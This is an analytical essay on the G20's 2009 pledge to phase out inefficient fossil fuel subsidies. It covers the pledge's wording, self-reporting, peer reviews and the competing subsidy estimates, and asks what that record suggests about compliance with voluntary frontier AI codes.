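# The compliance record of G20 climate pledges as evidence about voluntary frontier AI codes

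## Pledges by small groups of states, and why their record matters for AI

The G7 and the G20 are groups of governments whose leaders meet once a year and publish a joint text of promises. In 2009 the G20 leaders promised to phase out "inefficient" subsidies for coal, oil and gas. This is one of the longest-running of these promises, and they have repeated it many times since. More recently, governments in these groups have begun to agree voluntary codes of practice for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies or states say they will follow the codes, but they face no legal penalty if they do not. The subsidy promise has no legal force either, and its record is much longer, so it is a natural place to look for evidence about how AI codes will fare.

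That record is hard to interpret. G20 leaders made 107 commitments at the online Riyadh summit in November 2020. The G20 Research Group, a network of scholars and students coordinated from the University of Toronto, chose 20 to monitor (*G20 2020 Riyadh Interim Compliance Report*), including the renewed promise on fossil fuel subsidies, which also committed members to "targeted support for the poorest". A year later, Dawe, Noh and Ignatov (2021), in *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave the members an overall score of 70% for that promise. Ten of the twenty members received full marks, eight received partial marks, and Argentina and Mexico failed.

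Indonesia, one of the ten, got full marks. Its entry lists 22,000 solar-powered public lights, a pilot project to convert motorcycles to electric drive, and pandemic grants to the Solomon Islands, Timor-Leste and Fiji. It lists no cut to any fossil fuel subsidy, and neither do the entries for Turkey, China and Korea, which also got full marks. Korea's entry even includes new subsidies for hydrogen charging stations. France got a partial mark, although it had passed a law that bars the state from guaranteeing export loans for new oil projects from 2025 and for new gas projects from 2035. The United Kingdom's full mark rests in part on a real cut, the end of direct government support for fossil fuel energy abroad. The other governments may have made cuts that their entries omit, but the analysts were willing to give full marks without listing any.

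The 70% is an average of grades, not the share of subsidies that governments removed. A country earns 50% for partial compliance or for work in progress, as the Daily Maverick (2022) explained in an article on a later report in the series. Less than two weeks before the Riyadh summit, the environmental group Équiterre (2020) publicised an estimate by three research and campaign organisations in *G20 Backtracks on Fossil Fuel Funding Phase-Out in COVID-19 Recovery*. They estimated that G20 governments' support for fossil fuels had fallen by only 9% since 2014–2016, to $584 billion a year. The two figures can both be right, because the 70% measures graded compliance and the 9% measures the fall in support.

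### Clubs without a treaty

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The first summit in the series took place in Rambouillet, France, in 1975. The G20 leaders first met in Washington in 2008, during the financial crisis. The G20 includes the G7 countries and Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. The European Union is also a full member, and the African Union has been one since 2023.

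Both groups are clubs, in which a few states choose their own members and act without the rest of the world. Neither has a founding treaty, a permanent secretariat or a court. The G7 members therefore needed no treaty procedure in 2014 to suspend Russia from what was then the G8 over its annexation of Crimea. The presidency passes to a different member each year, and that member's government hosts the summit and steers the agenda. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the text in advance. Follow-up depends on the next host's interest, on reports that the leaders request from bodies such as the International Energy Agency, and on outsiders like the Research Group.

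Governments can bargain over the wording of a pledge. In 2020 European leaders agreed to endorse the Saudi hosts' idea of a "circular carbon economy", which they had objected to, in exchange for restoring the 2009 language on subsidies, according to Climate Home News (*Saudis and Europeans reach compromise on climate as G20 projects unity*). Restoring that language did not ensure that any government would act on it.

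Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law, meaning written undertakings that states intend as a guide to conduct but that create no legal obligation. In *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, a report for the legal committee of the Organization of American States, Hollis (2020) sorted international agreements into treaties, contracts and political commitments, whose force does not come from law. He compared the difference between binding and non-binding agreements to the difference between signing a contract, which can be taken to court, and agreeing to take a trip with friends, which cannot.

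A leader-level pledge is a political commitment made by heads of state or government, usually described as "politically binding". According to *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, a 1977 editorial comment in the American Journal of International Law, a state that breaks such an agreement owes no reparation and faces no court, but it is not free to act as if the agreement did not exist. One of its examples is a 1908 understanding under which Japan would check the emigration of labourers to the United States, and the United States would refrain from passing discriminatory laws to exclude them. Although probably nobody thought it legally binding, the understanding lasted sixteen years, until Congress passed such a law in 1924. It had advantages that a G20 pledge mostly lacks: there were only two parties, the terms were fairly definite, and each side had something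 the other wanted.

International lawyers are still working on the general rules for non-binding agreements; Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, took up the subject for the United Nations' International Law Commission. How much legal force would add in practice is also in dispute. The Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* presents the case for it: states judge a broken treaty more harshly than a broken political promise, legal agreements become part of bureaucratic routine and strengthen domestic advocates, and courts can at least sometimes apply them. A post on a Columbia Law School blog argues instead that the laws and policies a state adopts at home are what count, and that the legal status of the international text has little bearing on them. The two views overlap, since much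 of the Carnegie argument is also about domestic politics. The subsidy pledge cannot settle the dispute because there is no treaty version to compare it with.

### Keeping a promise and changing something

The Toronto analysts use the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which defines a commitment as a sentence in a summit text that is discrete, precise, politically binding, about the future, and addressed to the members themselves. A promise to continue past behaviour can qualify. The reasoning is that such a promise narrows a government's freedom to change course, and that without regular renewal the old commitment would lapse or dwindle. This is a fair argument, but the rule also means that a government can earn full marks for something it was going to do anyway.

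Suppose a person promises her family that she will keep going to work on weekdays, and she does. Her compliance is perfect, because compliance is conduct that matches what was promised, whatever caused it. Effectiveness is the change in conduct or outcome that would not have happened without the promise. Her promise has no effectiveness, because she would have gone to work anyway. It also lacks depth, which is how far a commitment requires someone to depart from what they would have done without it.

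Now suppose she has always driven to work, promises to cycle every day, and manages three days out of five. This promise was deeper than the first and she kept it less well, but it may have achieved more, because she now drives three fewer days a week. If her car was at the garage on those days, though, she would have cycled without the promise. A neighbour can measure her compliance by counting bicycle rides, but to measure the promise's effectiveness he also has to find out whether she could have driven.

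The Research Group's scores measure whether governments did what they promised. The Global Governance Program asks for conscious new or altered effort by governments after the summit, and its analysts give extra weight to evidence that an action followed from the commitment. But it does not require strict causality, and it allows that a government which fulfils a commitment by chance may have complied. This is defensible, since causes are hard to establish for twenty governments in a single year. A high score is therefore not evidence that a promise changed anything.

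The manual also defines "ambition", a concept close to depth, as the size of the change that a commitment requires from the status quo. The two can differ. If a country's coal use is already falling because gas is cheaper, a promise of a further fall is ambitious compared with today's level but shallow compared with what would have happened anyway. The manual's quick test of ambition is based on the verb. A commitment to do more than before ranks high, and one that members merely "reaffirm" ranks low. The 2020 subsidy promise would rank low on this test because it begins with "We reaffirm".

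The depth of a pledge matters because a good compliance average may mean that governments worked hard or that they promised little. The depth of the subsidy pledge also varies by member. Dawe and colleagues noted that the G20 has never agreed on criteria for an "inefficient" subsidy, and that each member has adopted its own definition. A government that defines the term narrowly enough has promised almost nothing.

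### Who has to act

The addressee of a commitment is the party that must act to keep it. For pledges on fossil fuel subsidies, the addressee is the government, which grants the tax break or sets the fuel price.

AI commitments differ in who is meant to act, and much loose talk about them comes from ignoring this. Some are promises governments make about their own conduct. At Bletchley Park in 2023, for example, governments resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. Others are codes that governments write for companies, such as the one the G7 produced the same year through the Hiroshima process. Companies also make promises in their own name at a government's request, as leading American developers did to the White House in 2023. A government can fund all the research it promised while companies ignore its code, or the reverse can happen.

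Climate compliance scores are most directly relevant to what governments promise to do themselves. Under the Global Governance Program's rules, a summit text that tells an outside party to act does not count as a commitment unless the members control that party, and the phrase "call on" normally disqualifies a sentence. A communiqué that only calls on AI developers to follow a code would therefore not be scored. The manual calls private actors' voluntary responses to a summit promise "second-order compliance", but a member's score depends on what its government did.

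National emissions targets are probably a closer parallel to a code for AI companies than the subsidy pledge is, even though the subsidy pledge is simpler and easier to check. The manual separates instruments, which a government controls directly, from outcomes, which it does not. Ending a subsidy is an instrument, while a national emissions target is an outcome, because the government reaches it only if power companies, carmakers and households change what they do.

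### The inference from climate to AI

The argument that the climate record bodes ill for AI codes has three premises, the last of which doubles as its conclusion:

1. Governments kept their club climate pledges weakly.
2. AI codes resemble those pledges in the respects that caused this.
3. So governments and companies will keep AI codes weakly too.

Each claim could be wrong independently. The claim about the climate record is ambiguous because "weakly" could refer to compliance or to effectiveness. Someone who means compliance has to explain why the Research Group's 70% figure is too high, while someone who means effectiveness has to estimate what subsidies would have been without the pledge, which nobody could observe.

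Climate pledges and AI codes are both voluntary and both come from small groups of powerful states, but these similarities matter only if they are what weakened the climate pledges. Undefined wording may have weakened them instead, a problem that an AI code with exact thresholds would avoid. Organised opposition is another possible cause. When the leaders made the pledge in 2009, the Los Angeles Times reported in *G-20 leaders to pledge to end subsidies for fossil fuels* that conservation groups expected strong resistance from energy companies that profit from government support. AI companies also have money at stake, so the comparison is stronger if opposition was the cause. If the cause was instead that millions of people buy fuel and notice its price, AI codes have no obvious counterpart.

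Even if the record of climate pledges is poor and AI codes resemble them, predicting that the codes will be neglected assumes that no new pressure favors compliance. A legislature might turn a voluntary code into law before compliance lapses, or large customters might require their suppliers to follow it. If any part of the argument fails, there is one less reason to expect governments and companies to neglect AI codes, but they might still do so for reasons unrelated to climate.

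## The 2009 G20 pledge on fossil fuel subsidies: wording, reporting and review

In Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders pledged in one sentence to "phase out and rationalize over the medium term inefficient fossil fuel subsidies" and to give the poorest people "targeted support". They told their energy and finance ministers to bring strategies and a timeline to the next summit. Governments had negotiated the wording of the pledge, and that wording explains much of what followed.

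*The G20 and Fossil Fuel Subsidies* (Skovgaard, 2021) reconstructs the bargaining from earlier research and interviews with former American officials. The United States and other members had tried for five years to get subsidies onto the G20's agenda. Saudi Arabia and several others had blocked them, which any member can do because the group decides by consensus. In 2009 the United States held the presidency and wrote the draft. The United Nations climate talks seemed stuck, and White House economists wanted a climate measure that also made economic sense. Most of the American draft survived, but other governments loosened it in ways that mattered later.

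### What each phrase left to the member

The American draft gave members five years. China insisted on "medium term", according to a former White House official whom Skovgaard interviewed. A five-year deadline would have expired in 2014, and anyone could then have checked who was late, but "medium term" set no date for such a check. The economist Joseph Aldy reported in *Policy Surveillance in the G20 Fossil Fuel Subsidies Agreement* (Climatic Change, 2017) that some governments took the phrase to mean 2020 or later. The G7, which does not include China, India or Saudi Arabia, later set itself a deadline of 2025.

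Brazil, Russia, India and China together got the word "rationalize" into the pledge. A government can rationalise a subsidy without ending it. For example, a government that has been selling cooking gas cheaply to everybody and now restricts the low price to some households has arguably done what it promised. The leaders did not specify which subsidies had to be phased out and which only had to be rationalised.

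The leaders included the word "inefficient" to allow exceptions. Aldy gives two: help with energy bills for poor households, and support for technologies such as carbon capture that lower the emissions from fossil fuels. Both are reasonable, but the leaders gave no test for distinguishing them from other subsidies. Officials from the members' ministries later discussed how to define "fossil fuel subsidies", "inefficient" and "wasteful consumption", and whether to count support for producers. They could not agree, so they left each country to decide all of these questions for itself. The lack of common definitions was probably more damaging than the missing deadline.

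The two versions of the pledge use the phrase "wasteful consumption" differently. The preamble to the Pittsburgh statement, which the G20 Research Group reprints in its collection of leaders' texts on energy, lists wasteful consumption as one of the harms that inefficient subsidies cause. The other version refers to inefficient subsidies "that encourage wasteful consumption", which can be read as an extra condition for a subsidy to be covered. A tax break for an oil driller might not meet it. The driller sells at the world price and motorists pay about what they would have paid anyway, so a government could argue, without having to persuade any other member, that the tax break does not increase fuel use.

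The clause about the poorest was meant to protect poor families, who suffer most when the price of cooking fuel jumps. But the leaders set no income level and did not define "targeted". At their Toronto summit in June 2010, they widened the clause to cover "vulnerable groups and their development needs".

The leaders also set no base year for measuring reductions and did not list the subsidies to be reduced. They cited an estimate, repeated in the White House's *G-20 Fact Sheet Energy Issues* (2010), that gradually removing existing subsidies by 2020 could leave global greenhouse gas emissions 10% lower than expected in 2050. That estimate covers all existing subsidies, but the leaders had promised to deal with only some of them and set no specific deadline.

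The vague wording is defensible. Skovgaard thinks several members would have rejected anything more specific, so the alternative may have been no pledge at all. Loose wording also let oil exporters and importers, rich countries and poor ones, sign the same text. Governments that weakened the text did not always ignore it afterwards. China, which removed the deadline, became one of the more active participants, while Saudi Arabia argued that the commitment did not apply to it.

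### The members' own lists

The ministers had nine months to produce their strategies. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2010) reported that G20 finance ministers, meeting in Busan on 5 June 2010, three weeks before the Toronto summit, welcomed the plans that "many" members had sent in. Some members had apparently not sent plans, although the Pittsburgh pledge made no exceptions.

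The members wrote their own entries in the G20's annex of *Implementation Strategies & Timetables* (2010). The American entry opens with a table of tax provisions that gives the description, expiry date and annual cost in lost revenue of each. The first provision listed is percentage depletion for oil and gas. The owner of a well may take deductions from taxable income as the oil is depleted. These deductions ordinarily stop once they add up to what the owner invested, but percentage depletion allows them to continue past that point. An outsider can look up such a provision, check its cost and find out a few years later whether it still exists.

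The G20 Research Group summarised members' proposals. Germany specified both what it would end and when: subsidised coal mining, by the end of 2018. Other entries were harder to check. China would "gradually reduce" a land tax relief for fossil fuel producers. Argentina would cut its household propane subsidy as more homes gained access to natural gas. Russia would implement the commitment through its general energy strategy and while joining the World Trade Organization. India proposed to work out a strategy once a group of ministers had made its recommendations.

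The leaders could have strengthened the pledge at the Toronto summit. The final communiqué dropped the word "voluntary", which leaked drafts had used to describe the phase-out, and *Countries Start to Outline their Plans to Phase-out Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, from the American environmental group NRDC, welcomed the change. But the leaders only welcomed strategies "based on national circumstances". The G20 could set common targets when its members wanted them. The Pembina Institute's *Leaked G20 documents Canada won't cut extra subsidies fossil fuels* notes that the same summit agreed on a joint target and timeline for cutting budget deficits, but on neither for subsidies.

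Within about a year of the pledge, more than a third of the G20's twenty members had declared that they had nothing to phase out. Skovgaard, relying on a 2013 study, counts seven that reported no fossil fuel subsidies: Australia, Brazil, France, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United Kingdom. A November 2010 count of members with no subsidy "subject to phase out" came to eight.

Suppose petrol in Saudi Arabia costs 10 cents a litre to extract and refine, sells for 20 cents at home and would sell for 60 cents abroad. The International Energy Agency (IEA) usually calculates the subsidy by multiplying the gap between the home price and the international price, here 40 cents, by the litres sold. The Saudi government instead compared the home price with the production cost, which in this example would show a profit of 10 cents a litre and no subsidy. Economists would generally side with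 the IEA, because the state gives up 40 cents a litre it could have earned, but no G20 text settled which method to use.

The British government used a definition that covers measures "reducing the costs or increasing the revenues of fossil-fuel producing companies". This looks wide enough to include a tax break for an oil company. Britain had such tax breaks and introduced more, but still reported that it gave no inefficient subsidies.

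From 2010, members reported their progress annually. According to Skovgaard, these reports dealt mainly with the subsidies each member had identified in its first submission. A subsidy that a government left out in 2010 therefore tended to go unreported in later years.

### The four agencies and the first outside check

At Pittsburgh the leaders also asked four international organisations to analyse the scale and effects of energy subsidies and to suggest how members could carry out the pledge. The four were the IEA, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the World Bank, and OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. They delivered a joint report in time for the Toronto summit and continued to supply analysis afterwards. They could not correct a member's self-reported list, but others could compare it with the organisations' figures. For 2011, Aldy found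 that Saudi Arabia, Russia and China had each reported zero subsidies to consumers, while the IEA's estimates for them were in the range of $30 billion to $60 billion.

The G20 leaders' request also changed the agencies' own work. OECD officials told Skovgaard that their member states let them scrutinise national fossil fuel subsidies only after the G20 had acted. The IEA also published more on the subject, but OPEC did little beyond what the leaders had requested.

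The members' submissions became public in August 2010. That November, Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, and Earth Track, which researches energy subsidies, published *G20 Fossil-Fuel Subsidy Phase Out* (2010). They called it the first independent evaluation of the pledge. It compared the official submissions with other studies of the same countries' subsidies.

Their main finding was that no country had begun a reform because of the G20. The reforms that members reported were ones they already had in hand, and some were at such an early stage that they might never happen. Earth Track's summary of the evidence includes these points:

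- Eight of the twenty members declared no subsidies subject to phase-out, and two of the eight, Japan and the United Kingdom, supplied no information at all.
- Of the other twelve, only the United States listed more than ten subsidies for reform.
- Indonesia, Russia and Mexico discussed energy subsidies in general without naming a specific policy.
- Some countries that reported very little had tens of billions of dollars in subsidies according to other studies.

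Steve Kretzmann of Oil Change International concluded that the G20 was "neither revealing nor removing fossil fuel subsidies". He was a campaigner, and fourteen months is a short time to judge a "medium term" promise, so the finding about reforms is weaker evidence than it sounds. The findings about reporting do not have this problem, because the deadline for submissions had passed and anyone could see the gaps. Earth Track returned to the subject two years later in *Phasing Out Fossil-Fuel Subsidies in the G20* (2012), and judged that the effort was failing and that members were "changing their definitions, not their subsidy policies".

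The 2010 evaluation also collected the arguments governments used to keep subsidies off the list. Some argued that the subsidised fuel was cleaner than the one it replaced. Others treated a tax break as part of the normal tax system, and so not a special favour they had to report. Some pointed to jobs or rural development. Others argued that a subsidy did no harm if prices stayed above a reference price. Some, including Saudi Arabia, argued that no subsidy existed if prices covered production costs. A few of these arguments may be right in particular cases, but the problem was that each government decided for itself whether its subsidies counted.

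The two organisations' proposed fixes included a standard form, a board that could send back incomplete submissions, and a technical committee of independent experts. Their most useful proposal was to separate reporting from reform. Under the G20's procedure, a government that listed a subsidy was more or less promising to get rid of it, so it had good reason to keep the list short. If members had to report every subsidy first and debate which were inefficient afterwards, they would have less reason to leave any out. A code for AI developers could have the same problem, since a company that has to fix every hazard it reports has a reason to report few.

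### Peer reviews

At their 2012 summit, G20 leaders asked finance ministers to explore voluntary peer reviews, in which some members examine another member's policies at that member's invitation. Mexico, which held the presidency, had persuaded the others to accept this. In 2013 the leaders backed a process they called "country-owned". Skovgaard writes that peer review then replaced self-reporting as the G20's main activity on subsidies.

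The reviews were accurately described as "country-owned". Reviewers examined the subsidies that the government under review had identified for phase-out, and went further only if it agreed. The government also decided whether outside experts and non-G20 countries could take part. Reviews came in pairs, one of a developed country and one of an emerging economy, to avoid complaints of double standards.

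China and the United States were the first countries reviewed, in a process that began in 2014 and led to published reviews in 2016. The United States, Germany, Indonesia, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD reviewed China. China, Germany, Mexico and the OECD reviewed the United States. Germany and Mexico followed in 2017, and Indonesia and Italy in 2019. The OECD chaired every review, and by 2019 the panels also included the IEA, the World Bank and IISD. Argentina and Canada were planning reviews when Skovgaard wrote. IISD's *Solo Acts* (November 2025) named the same six countries, but not Argentina or Canada, as examples of governments that had completed a review.

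All six countries reviewed had already admitted to having inefficient subsidies. The British government ruled out a review, saying it had no such subsidies. Peer review therefore missed the countries whose claims most needed checking. Ten years after Pittsburgh, IISD and other civil society groups were still calling for a timetable for reviewing every member.

In preparing for the American review, officials from several agencies searched for subsidies that earlier reports had missed. They found five: four exemptions for producers and a cap on liability, with values ranging from nothing to $342 million. The government included all five in its 2015 self-report, though none had been in its 2014 progress report. It also listed its help with heating bills for low-income households as a subsidy, but not as an inefficient one.

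The reviewers accepted the whole list, including the argument about heating bills. They added federal spending on inland waterways that ships use mainly to carry fossil fuels, which they considered a subsidy although the Americans had left it out. The correction was modest, but it came from foreign governments examining a powerful country's accounts, and self-reporting would not have produced it.

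President Obama had tried to end the large tax breaks for oil, gas and coal, but Republicans and Democrats from producing states had stopped him in Congress. His administration could change three of the newly listed subsidies without Congress: the liability cap and two exemptions from royalties on oil and gas. It changed the cap in 2014 and the exemptions in 2016. Together the three were worth tens of millions of dollars a year, out of several billion in federal subsidies. The Trump administration later weakened both royalty reforms but did not change the cap.

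Skovgaard concludes that the Obama administration lived up to the pledge as far as it could, and this seems right as a verdict on compliance. But officials told him that the decisions were well under way before the peer review, and that the Department of the Interior had made them without reference to the G20. On this evidence, the government would have done the same without the pledge, so its compliance does not show that the pledge was effective.

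In Indonesia's 2019 review, the reviewers praised the government's earlier reforms, noted that its subsidies had recently risen again, and recommended that it find out more about its support for producers. The government had to collect new data on that support to prepare for the review, so the gain was again better information. Germany's review drew criticism for leaving out some subsidies.

### Aldy's case for policy surveillance

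Aldy is more hopeful about the arrangement than the campaigners were. He accepts that no one can enforce a summit pledge, but argues that leaders can make breaking it more politically damaging by making failure visible. He calls the process "policy surveillance", in which governments publish plans, and experts and peers analyse what each government has done and what it achieved.

He thinks the subsidy pledge suits this well. It concerns a policy that governments control directly, unlike national emissions. It also applied to all members, while the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, set emission limits for only about one country in five. Subsidy reform is in most countries' financial interest, so the pledge could help officials who already wanted reform. A finance minister losing an argument with the energy minister can cite the leaders' pledge. Industries often defend cheap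 fuel by arguing that foreign competitors have it too, and published evidence that other countries are cutting subsidies would weaken that defence. Governments that want to reform but fear riots over fuel prices can learn from others how to do it.

Aldy cites the Toxics Release Inventory, an American register in which firms disclose their toxic pollution, as evidence that disclosure changes behaviour. Share prices fell when the figures came out, and some of the firms then reduced their emissions voluntarily. American law requires firms to report to the register using a common list of chemicals, whereas G20 members could choose to report nothing and each drew up its own list of subsidies.

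The record supports parts of his case. The American search for missing subsidies, the Indonesian data and the OECD's new mandate all improved the information available, and it is hard to see what else would have produced them at the time. Even a false report of zero subsidies can be informative when it can be compared with an IEA estimate of $30 billion.

There is much less evidence that information turned into pressure. Skovgaard searched the New York Times and the Washington Post from 2009 to 2019 and found 100 articles on fossil fuel subsidy reform. Six mentioned both the G20 and American subsidies, and none used the pledge to argue for reform in the United States. Neither newspaper mentioned the peer review, so American voters are unlikely to have noticed it.

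Britain never had a peer review, but it is a better example of the mechanism Aldy has in mind. In 2013 a House of Commons committee investigated energy subsidies and rejected the government's claim to have none. The committee counted the reduced rate of value-added tax on household energy as a subsidy of £3.6 billion. It also counted tax rebates for fracking and for oil and gas fields that were expensive to develop. Skovgaard found 23 articles in two British newspapers that connected British subsidies with the G20. Members of Parliament could embarrass ministers because Britain had campaigned for subsidy reform abroad. The embarrassment forced ministers to defend their definition of a subsidy in public, which nobody in the G20 had made them do, but it did not bring reform. The government gave the same answer for years and kept adding tax breaks for oil and gas.

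Aldy acknowledges most of these weaknesses. He warns that if countries cannot agree on what a subsidy is, reviewers can neither highlight success nor shame failure. He also notes that subsidies are a secondary subject at summits, where leaders may prefer to use their influence on more urgent matters. He reports that 30 countries had promised, through the G20 or a similar Asia-Pacific group, to end fossil fuel subsidies. In 2010, 22 of them submitted climate goals and policies under the Copenhagen Accord, a United Nations agreement reached three months after Pittsburgh. None of the 22 included subsidy reform, which counts against the hopeful view.

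His article is best read as arguing that this kind of surveillance could work if members had to take part and shared a definition. The G20 required neither. By early 2020 members had discussed bringing back compulsory self-reports, this time with international organisations checking them, but had not agreed to do so. The G7 agreed to work towards a common definition of "inefficient" only in 2024, according to researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE). The researchers also found that nobody consistently tracks any of the joint pledges on subsidies, and that no G20 country regularly reports its spending on subsidies, although the United Nations' development goals call for it.

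### Fifteen years of repetition, and Johannesburg

G20 leaders reaffirmed the pledge at every summit until 2017. In Hamburg that year, the United States, now under President Trump, opposed it, and the leaders left it out of the joint text. The other nineteen members put it in a separate action plan and endorsed it again without the United States in 2018. The leaders restored it to the joint declaration at Osaka in 2019 and renewed it at the Riyadh summit in 2020. IISD's *G20 Leaders Push Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability for Inclusive Growth* describes the pledge as reaffirmed by leaders every year since 2009, which is true only if the texts without the United States are counted.

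Repeating the pledge kept the subject on the agenda and helped the idea spread to other groups of governments. But the leaders could reaffirm it so often partly because doing so required nothing of them. The pledge set no date, so the "medium term" started again at each summit.

In Johannesburg in November 2025, the leaders did not restate the pledge. The G20 (2025) declaration mentions subsidies only for fishing, where it welcomes a World Trade Organization agreement. IISD called the omission the most glaring in the text and pointed out that the G7 had dropped its own version earlier that year. A general refusal to discuss climate cannot explain the omission, because the other governments, over American opposition, reaffirmed the Paris Agreement's temperature goals and the aim of net zero emissions by around mid-century. They also supported efforts to triple the world's renewable energy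 capacity.

It is unclear whether the pledge has lapsed. The leaders did not withdraw it, no deadline has passed, and the G20 has no rule for pledges that a summit does not repeat. The next presidency, for 2026, went to the United States, whose opposition had removed the pledge from the joint text in 2017.

Some governments have moved the work to a smaller group with stricter entry terms, the Coalition on Phasing Out Fossil Fuel Incentives Including Subsidies. Its members commit to publishing an inventory of their subsidies and a plan to end them. Oil Change International and Earth Track had recommended a similar separation of reporting from reform in 2010. In late 2025, IISD counted 17 members, of which seven had published or updated an inventory and two, Belgium and the Netherlands, had submitted a plan. Only Canada, France and the United Kingdom were G20 countries, and France and the United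 Kingdom had both told the G20 that they had no subsidies to phase out.

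## What happened to fossil fuel subsidies after 2009

In one week of August 2023, two organisations published figures for fossil fuel support in 2022. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counted $1.3 trillion of "explicit" subsidies worldwide, while IISD counted $1.4 trillion of public support in the G20 alone, as Axios' *The staying power of fossil fuel subsidies* (2023) reported. The G20 figure could exceed the world figure because the two organisations counted different things. IISD included $322 billion of investment by state-owned energy companies and $50 billion of lending by public banks, according to an article in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication. Subsidies proper made up about $1 trillion of IISD's total. Whether G20 governments appear to have kept their promise therefore depends a good deal on the method of counting, and it also depends on the price of oil.

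### Three ways of counting

The IEA uses the price gap, the method by which it found subsidies in Saudi Arabia that the government did not report. The formula in the IEA's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies* is:

Subsidy = (reference price − consumer price) × quantity consumed

The reference price represents the full cost of supply. For a country that imports petrol, it is the price at the nearest trading hub plus freight, insurance, distribution and any value-added tax (VAT). For an exporter, the IEA starts from the same hub price but subtracts freight and insurance, which gives roughly what the fuel would have earned abroad. An exporter's subsidy is often forgone income, so it may not appear in the budget. The method covers only policies that lower the price consumers pay, which excludes, for example, a tax break for an oil driller. The IEA accepts that its figures understate the total.

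The OECD (2025) inventory lists individual measures from governments' own budget documents. It adds up direct payments and the tax revenue that governments give up through exemptions and lower rates, so it includes tax breaks for drillers. But the size of a tax break depends on the tax that would otherwise apply, and each country has its own normal rate. Suppose ordinary diesel is taxed at 40 cents a litre and farmers pay 20 cents. The inventory records a concession of 20 cents. If the government raises only the ordinary rate, to 50 cents, the recorded concession grows to 30 cents, although farmers pay the same as before and everybody else pays more. The inventory also records more support in countries that publish more about their measures, which can make an open government look worse than a secretive one.

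*Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, separates explicit from implicit subsidies. Explicit subsidies are the gap between what fuel costs to supply and the lower price it sells for, plus a smaller amount of support for producers. Implicit subsidies are the environmental costs left out of the price, plus some forgone consumption tax. If a litre of petrol costs 90 cents to supply, causes 40 cents of environmental damage and sells for 90 cents, the explicit subsidy is zero and the implicit subsidy is at least 40 cents. The paper estimates explicit subsidies of $725 billion and implicit subsidies of $6.7 trillion for 2024.

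Estimates in the trillions attract the most criticism. NCEA (2025), an American energy think tank, objects that many subsidy totals rely on interpolation when researchers could measure what governments spend. The objection has some merit, since about a sixth of the IMF's combined total is the cost of traffic jams, accidents and road wear, which few people would call a subsidy to fossil fuels. Black and colleagues themselves suggest that readers who dislike the term can call implicit subsidies "underpriced environmental costs". But government spending alone is too narrow a measure, because a state oil company can sell petrol at a third of the world price without receiving any money from the budget.

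Explicit subsidies are the better measure of compliance with the 2009 pledge, because the leaders promised to end subsidies, not to charge for pollution. The implicit estimates are more useful for judging how ambitious the pledge was. Coal is the most polluting fuel but gets almost no explicit subsidy, so even full compliance would have done little to reduce its use. Black and colleagues calculate that removing every explicit subsidy in the world would lower carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 by only 6% relative to what they would otherwise be. If fuel prices also covered environmental costs, emissions would be 46% lower.

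Whether a policy counts as a subsidy can also depend on the method used. The OECD counts the reduced rate of VAT on British household energy as support, as the House of Commons committee did. Under the IMF's method, the reduced rate is not an explicit subsidy as long as households pay more than it costs to supply the energy.

### Why the total follows the oil price

Suppose petrol in a country has a reference price of $0.90 a litre but sells for $0.60 at the pump, and drivers use 10 billion litres a year. The subsidy is $0.30 a litre, or $3 billion a year. If a rise in the world price takes the reference price to $1.20, and the government changes nothing and people buy as much as before, the subsidy doubles to $6 billion. If the reference price instead falls to $0.60, the subsidy disappears, again without any decision by the government.

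Now suppose the government does reform, and raises the pump price by 25%, from $0.60 to $0.75, when the reference price reaches $1.20. The gap is $0.45 and the subsidy is $4.5 billion. This is 50% more than before the reform, so someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the government had broken its promise. Measuring the reform's effect requires holding the reference price constant. At $1.20, the old policy would have cost $6 billion, so the reform saved $1.5 billion, or somewhat more if drivers bought less petrol.

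A raw total of subsidies therefore cannot show compliance. A count of AI incidents would have a similar problem, because it could rise as more people used the systems, even if every developer followed its code.

Hizliok, Monsignori and Scheer of the London School of Economics compared fossil fuel subsidies with GDP in 2010 and in 2022, and found that the ratio had fallen in only 32% of G20 countries. Dividing by GDP corrects for economic growth but not for the price of oil, and extreme fuel prices in 2022 make the countries' record look worse. Ending the comparison in 2020, when prices had collapsed, would probably make the record look much better but would be just as misleading.

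### The totals from 2009 to 2026

No good baseline exists from before the pledge. The IEA's published series starts in 2010, the OECD launched its inventory in 2013, and the latest IMF series starts in 2015. The figures for the early years are scattered. An IEA estimate from around the time of the pledge put world subsidies at over $550 billion a year, according to BusinessGreen's *IEA reveals fossil fuel subsidies top $550bn*. The OECD found subsidies of $160 billion to $200 billion a year in rich and large emerging economies from 2010 to 2014, with a slight dip towards the end, according to Shankleman's *Fossil fuel subsidies are falling*.

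The table gives later world totals in billions of dollars. The combined column adds the OECD's inventory to the IEA's price gap.

| Year | IMF, explicit | IEA, price gap | OECD and IEA combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 470 | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,400 | over 1,000 | over 1,400 |
| 2023 | – | 634 | 1,031 (without the US) |
| 2024 | 725 | 598 | 916 (without the US) |

The IMF figure for 2020 is 8% of the $5.9 trillion total in *Still not getting energy prices right* (2021), and the later IMF figures come from Black and colleagues. The combined figure for 2022 comes from the OECD (2023), and the combined figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the OECD's *Government support for fossil fuels remains high despite a 10% decline* (2025). For 2024, the OECD inventory total was $371 billion and the IEA's price-gap estimate was $598 billion. Their sum exceeds the combined total, presumably because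 the agencies remove overlaps.

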